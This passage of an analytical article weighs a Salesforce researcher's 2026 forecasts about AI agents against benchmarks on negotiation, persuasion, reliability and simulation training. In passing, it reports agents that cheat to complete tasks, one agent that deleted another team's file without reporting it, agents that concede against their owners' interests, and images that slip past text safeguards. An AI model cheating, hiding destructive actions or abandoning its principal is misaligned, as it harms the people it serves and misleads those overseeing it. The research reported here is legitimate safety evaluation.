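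### Agents that agree too easily

Savarese's laboratory calls the extreme form of this accommodation "echoing". In an example from the essay on the semantic layer, a customer's agent asks for a full refund on shoes that pinch. When the shop's agent mentions a 15% restocking fee, the customer's agent calls it reasonable, then suggests a higher one. They eventually agree that the customer should keep the shoes and pay 25%. Adam Earle, who leads the research, attributes this to training that rewards models for being helpful and agreeable, which suits a conversation with a customer but not one with an opponent. The example is meant to illustrate the problem, and the essay doesn't say how often it happens.

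Anthropic saw a milder version in September 2026, when its employees' agents traded books in *Project Swap* (2026). Some cooperative agents accepted books their owners had ranked lower so that every agent could get one, 凤凰网 reports. A car buyer wouldn't want an agent to do that with a dealer, though it is considerate among colleagues. Overall, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they had too little information about their owners. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of two books matched its owner's 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

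These results help explain why the third stage is harder than the second. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a clear request and a clear result, but struggle when the other agent has its own goals. An agent can treat its company's inventory agent as a tool, but not a dealer's sales agent, which has its own goals.

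### One persuader in a network

The other main experiment in the December post was on persuasion in groups. Researchers from UCLA and Salesforce describe it in *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026). They placed agents in networks of 18 to 42, modelled on Twitter, and had either one agent argue for a policy statement or two agents argue opposite sides. The agents could post, comment, like and repost for ten rounds. After each round, the researchers measured each agent's agreement with the statement on a scale from 0 to 1. They ran each combination of four models, five networks, 55 statements and one or two persuaders twice, for a total of 4,400 simulations.

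Venkit and colleagues write that a single persuader "shifted entire networks", which is too strong. In the four sparser networks, between 69% and 83% of the agents moved at least 0.1 towards the persuader. In the densest one, only 22% to 52% did, depending on the model. When there was only one persuader, seeing more of its posts also didn't predict more movement, so it is unclear how much of the shift the posts caused.

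The evidence is clearer with two persuaders, where direct exposure to either side moved agents towards it in all four models. But 57.8% of GPT-4o agents wavered, about three times as many as with one persuader. Agents that repeated a persuader's position could also influence others, although usually much less than the persuader did. Only 0.18% of the agents' messages openly reversed a position, but another 12.4% softened one, a figure the post leaves out.

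So a company can't always tell from its agents' messages that an outsider has influenced them. But the agents in the test were discussing policies, not spending money, and the newest models were from 2025. An agent with a fixed budget and shopping list might be harder to influence.

In a third experiment, seller agents tried to talk buyer agents out of their first choice, such as a BMW 3 Series, and into an alternative, such as a Tesla. Across 450 scenarios and six models, adding product photos or Instagram- or Quora-style posts made sales pitches about 17% more persuasive than text alone, while LinkedIn-style posts made the models more sceptical. The December post also reports that images can get past safeguards designed for text. Outside Salesforce, Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents and found that some tactics weakened the opposing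 agent's ability to represent its user, according to 凤凰网.

### Protocols first, bargaining later

Savarese correctly predicted that agents from different companies would need common protocols and that companies would start using them. A2A was in use by March 2026, and Salesforce has also backed a standard for purchases. The semantic layer, which he called new for 2026, had not become a shared standard by early December, so that part of his forecast is behind schedule.

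Savarese's forecast that agents would bargain across companies has not yet become ordinary business practice, but its deadline is around mid-2027. To fulfil it, customers' agents would have to get companies' agents to agree to different terms in ordinary purchases. More shopping through ChatGPT or Muse wouldn't count if those agents simply paid the listed price. His own experiments suggest that companies would have good reason to hesitate before letting their sales agents negotiate.

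## Have agents become as reliable as he predicted?

The agents in Savarese's car negotiations had useful information and failed to use it. He has argued since at least 2025 that such failures are typical, because capable models can go wrong on things that people find easy. His example was a riddle, which Goldman (2025) reported that May in *Wanted*, an article for Fortune.

A man has to take a fox, a chicken and a sack of corn across a river. If he leaves them unattended, the fox will eat the chicken and the chicken will eat the corn. His boat can carry him and three other things. How does he cross in the fewest steps?

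The man in the riddle can take everything in one trip. A ChatGPT model from 2024 answered with seven steps, moving the chicken back and forth. That is the solution to the familiar version of the riddle, in which the boat holds only the man and one other thing.

This unevenness is called *jagged intelligence*. Salesforce's *Jagged Intelligence in the Enterprise* credits the term to Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, and introduces a test for it called SIMPLE. The test has 225 questions, each easy enough that at least a tenth of high-school students should solve it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did about 30% better than earlier models but still got many questions wrong. A shop's agent could make the same kind of mistake by booking its usual courier for a customer who has asked to collect the boots herself.

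### Capability and consistency

Enterprise General Intelligence (EGI) is Savarese's name for business AI without this weakness. In Salesforce's *How Enterprise General Intelligence (EGI) Will Form a New Business Imperative*, he rated systems on capability, the ability to handle complex business work, and consistency, the ability to deliver predictable results. He compared the combinations to athletes. A "prodigy" does impressive work unreliably, while a "workhorse", such as some traditional software, does a narrow job properly every time. A "champion" is both capable and consistent, and a "generalist" is neither.

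He wrote that champions were "already beginning to emerge". He told Goldman that EGI was much easier to pin down than artificial general intelligence, which he called a moving target. But he didn't say what score on either axis would make a system a champion. Others define EGI differently. In SiliconANGLE's *The AGI debate is misguided. The bigger potential is Enterprise General Intelligence* (2025), Prem Natarajan, chief scientist of the bank Capital One, used the term for systems that pursue goals across a company's software without constant supervision. That definition puts more weight on autonomy than on consistency.

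### Why 99% and not 90%

Savarese came closest to setting a reliability standard in the five-trends article for Salesforce: "90% accuracy won't cut it. Business requires 99%." He didn't explain the numbers, but his call for higher accuracy has some support, because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of steps in a job.

Suppose an agent handling the boots exchange has to identify the customer, find the order, check the stock, book the courier and update the records. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the agent will get the whole exchange right about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). At 99% per step, that rises to about 95%. For a 20-step job, the figures are about 12% and 82%, so even 99% per step would be too low for some long jobs.

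Real jobs differ from this calculation, often in the agent's favour. Errors tend to cluster, because one confusing request can spoil several steps. If every error fell in the same tenth of exchanges, the agent would still complete 90% of them. Agents can also recover from errors, for instance by trying again when the courier's system rejects a postcode. And the calculation treats all errors alike, although a clumsy sentence harms a company much less than a duplicate refund.

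A test of office work shows failures both compounding and clustering. *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gave models 1,117 tasks in areas such as personnel and IT support. A model had to pass every check on a task to complete it. The leader in July, Claude Fable 5, passed 79% of the checks but completed only 51% of the tasks. The firm's sample task had five checks. If a model had a 79% chance of passing each check, independently of the others, it would complete about 31% of such tasks. The number of checks may vary between tasks, but the gap between 31% and 51% suggests that failures cluster in the same tasks.

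Savarese's remark also conflates accuracy with consistency. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* by running each task several times, finding the share of successes *p*, and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

Two agents can therefore both be 90% accurate and differ greatly in consistency. One that always fails the same tenth of tasks scores 1, while one with a 90% chance of success on every task scores 0.64. A company can give the first agent's problem tasks to staff, but it can't know when the second will fail. Rabanser and colleagues agree with Savarese that 90% may be too low. They argue that an agent with that success rate and unpredictable failures could be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

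Even people don't reach 99% on every job, though. In *OS-Marathon* (2026), a test of long, repetitive computer tasks, humans completed 82.6% of the tasks. The best agent, which used a model from early 2026, completed 11.5%.

### How agents score on business work

Savarese co-wrote *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), one of the first broad tests of agents in sales and customer service. It set agents 19 kinds of task in a Salesforce system filled with invented data. Leading agents succeeded about 58% of the time when they received the whole request at once, and 35% of the time when they had to get missing details from a simulated user. They also showed almost no awareness of confidentiality, and telling them to protect confidential information often made them worse at their tasks.

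Salesforce used these scores in its marketing, arguing that "generic" agents do badly because they lack the company data and context that its own platform supplies. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, since the models tested are from 2025 or earlier.

In October 2026, three Salesforce researchers published *CRM-Agent-Bench*, a different test with newer models (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026). It gave 16 systems 555 tasks and checked whether each system had changed the right records, followed the rules and left everything else alone. One agent gave a correct reply and its actions passed the checks, but it had put through a $15.50 purchase twice. The grader caught this only because the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

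The systems' scores ranged from 64.3% to 83.6%. Customer support, one of the main jobs Salesforce sells agents for, was the hardest area, with an average of 56%. Comparing these results with the 35% from 2025 wouldn't measure progress, because the tasks and grading are different.

Banerjee and colleagues also ran the test three times. The leader, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged 85.5% but passed only 78.2% of the tasks in all three runs. With the same 85.5% chance on every task, it would have passed only about 63% of them in all three. Its failures were therefore often on the same tasks. That makes it more predictable than its average suggests, but its results are still well short of 99%.

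The same model did very badly on a test of cheating. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the AI security firm Gray Swan measured how often agents cheated to complete ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space, deleted a file another team was using and didn't report it.

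The results support Savarese's broader point that a high average score doesn't make an agent dependable. A company that chose a model only by its score on Salesforce's test would have picked the model with the worst cheating in Gray Swan's test. However, cheating is not the same as inconsistency, since an agent could cheat every time.

Rabanser and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on consistency. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. Accuracy improved much more than overall reliability, which rose moderately on customer service tasks and barely at all on general assistant tasks. Newer models were better at estimating how likely they were to be right, and they broke fewer rules. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The study covers only two benchmarks, one with just 26 tasks, and its newest models,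 including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors.

### Is performance "saturating"?

In March 2026, Savarese told reporters that although models were growing in size and capability, "their performance is fundamentally saturating", according to CIO. As a claim about what models can do, this was wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) introduced a test of the same name, made up of difficult questions from many academic fields, on which the best score at the time was 8%. Codersera's *AI Agent Benchmark Roundup May 2026* (2026) lists a leading score of 64.7%. In November, Anthropic (2026) reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

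That month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, also released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* in the newsletter Understanding AI (2026). The hypothesis, about how prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and outside computer checks in Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also confirmed it.

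Savarese had made the narrower claim in the five-trends article that "training on text data alone has hit a saturation point." The gains of 2026 don't disprove this, because AI developers also rely on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for achieving good results. Savarese recommends reinforcement learning too. He told reporters that agents struggle with long jobs and with cases that are rare in their training data, and that they need to learn from experience. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability has improved slowly, which fits that diagnosis better than it fits a general limit on performance.

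### Practice in an invented workplace

In late 2025, Salesforce introduced eVerse, a system for giving agents this experience. Savarese explained its three steps in Stack Overflow's *Simulating lousy conversations* (2025) and the five-trends article.

1. Engineers use a small amount of real business data to generate many invented scenarios, such as a customer returning a product with half the details missing. For phone agents, they add accents, interruptions and bad connections.
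2. The agent attempts each scenario and gets a score. Some measures are simple, such as whether it took the correct action, while others estimate whether the simulated customer was satisfied. Human experts check some critical cases.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent so that it becomes more likely to repeat what worked. The cycle then starts again.

Simulation is useful only if the scenarios resemble real work. Salesforce's *Introducing eVerse* claims that 90% of experts rated its synthetic data realistic or very realistic, and gives CRMArena-Pro as its example. But Huang and colleagues reported lower figures of 66.7% for CRMArena-Pro's data on business customers and 62.3% for its data on consumers. The 90% may come from another study that Salesforce doesn't name.

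Savarese's main evidence that the method works is a pilot on billing questions at UCSF Health, a hospital system in San Francisco. He wrote in the five-trends article that it achieved 88% task coverage, compared with 60–70% for "traditional approaches". These are Salesforce's own figures. The comparison is weaker than it looks because, when Salesforce announced eVerse, it described the 60–70% as the share of enquiries to healthcare contact centres that are routine enough for AI to handle fully, not as the score of a rival system at UCSF. Salesforce also described the result as "up to" 88%, from preliminary evaluations, and Savarese gave Stack Overflow a range of 84–88%.

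The pilot's 88% coverage also can't be attributed to simulation alone, because the agent calls in a human expert when it doesn't know an answer, and the system retains what the expert teaches it. Nor does coverage measure accuracy, since an agent can take on an enquiry and get it wrong. Salesforce separately reports that this kind of training raised success on business tasks from 19% to 88%. The two 88% figures apparently match by coincidence, since one measures coverage and the other success.

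### Fixed rules for critical steps

Salesforce has also reduced how much it leaves to the model. Its Agent Script feature lets a company write certain steps as instructions that run the same way every time, while the language model interprets what the customer wants and handles the rest. In the boots exchange, a rule could prevent the agent from booking a courier until it had confirmed the customer's identity. Nancy Xu, a Salesforce vice president, used identity checks as her example in Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents* (2025), arguing that a company can't use an agent at scale if the agent skips them.

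In its guidance for software architects, Salesforce says that language models can produce different outcomes from identical inputs, which is unacceptable for approving loans or triaging patients. *A Practical Guide to Reliable AI Agents That Work*, also from Salesforce, says that language models alone "aren't reliable engines for agents" and that the company saw this in its own first deployments. Madhav Thattai, a Salesforce executive, told the trade site Salesforce Ben that "90% consistency is not okay" in finance or healthcare.

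These admissions are good evidence for Savarese's diagnosis, because they are awkward for a company that sells agents. They are weaker evidence that simulation is the solution, since Salesforce would have less need for fixed rules if training had made the models dependable enough. Savarese favours using both simulation and fixed rules, and told Stack Overflow that the rules could help keep agents within bounds. But while rules can force an agent to check an order before changing it, they can't ensure that it has correctly identified the order the customer means.

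### What buyers and regulators will ask for

Besides the new lines in tenders, Savarese predicted that by about mid-2027 buyers would ask how many simulated hours an agent had completed and which unusual cases it had met. His forecast about regulators is much less detailed. Under the heading of his simulation trend, he wrote that "regulators will demand proof", but he discussed only buyers in the text below and named neither a regulator nor a date.

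One part of Savarese's prediction has already come true, as several new business benchmarks emerged in 2026. Salesforce's own researchers published CRM-Agent-Bench, while ServiceNow, a competitor, developed the tasks behind EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA. IBM worked with Artificial Analysis on a test of IT operations in which every leading model scored below 50%. Savarese wanted tests of both capability and consistency, and CRM-Agent-Bench comes close because it reports results from repeated runs.

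It is still unclear how far tenders and regulators have begun to require such results. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot into full use, which suggests that this was not yet routine in 2026. InternetUA reports that Gray Swan's tracker is partly meant to help companies judge the risks of using a model. Buyers can therefore already consult independent results without requiring them in a contract.

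Simulated hours would also be a poor thing for buyers to ask for. A vendor could run an agent through thousands of hours of easy cases, and a vendor that builds its own simulator decides what counts as a pass. Buyers would learn more from a test the vendor hasn't seen. Gray Swan, for example, keeps its questions private so that they don't end up in training data.

### AI that understands physical space

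Savarese's fifth trend was spatial intelligence, the ability to perceive three-dimensional space and act in it. For the coming year he expected shopping environments that adjust to the customer in real time and AI that helps repair technicians by reasoning about how a machine's parts fit together. He also cited Amazon's warehouse robots as an early example. The underlying skills were still weak in November 2026. In *Embodied First Exam* (2026), the three strongest agents succeeded in 38% of their attempts at transporting objects, their best type of task, and 11% at using tools, their worst. These scores make it unlikely that an agent could soon be trusted with unfamiliar physical work. They don't rule out narrow commercial uses in places like warehouses, which can be easier because a company controls the layout and repeats the same few jobs.

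### Which forecasts have come true?

| Forecast | Due | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New benchmarks for business AI will emerge | 2026 | Right, although Salesforce produced some of them itself. |
| AI with both high capability and high consistency is "already beginning to emerge" (2025) | Already happening, by his account | Not shown. The leader on Salesforce's own test averages 85.5%, against his standard of 99%. |
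| Model performance is "fundamentally saturating" (March 2026) | Already happening, by his account | Wrong about capability. Closer to right about reliability, which has improved slowly. |
| Buyers will demand records of simulated training | About mid-2027 | Not yet due. |
| Measures of capability and consistency will appear in every tender | About mid-2027 | Not yet due, and "every" is very unlikely. |
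| Regulators will demand proof of simulated training | No clear date | Open. |
| Spatial intelligence will reach shops and field service | First uses by about the end of 2026 | Almost due and unproven. Agents still fail most physical tasks in tests. |
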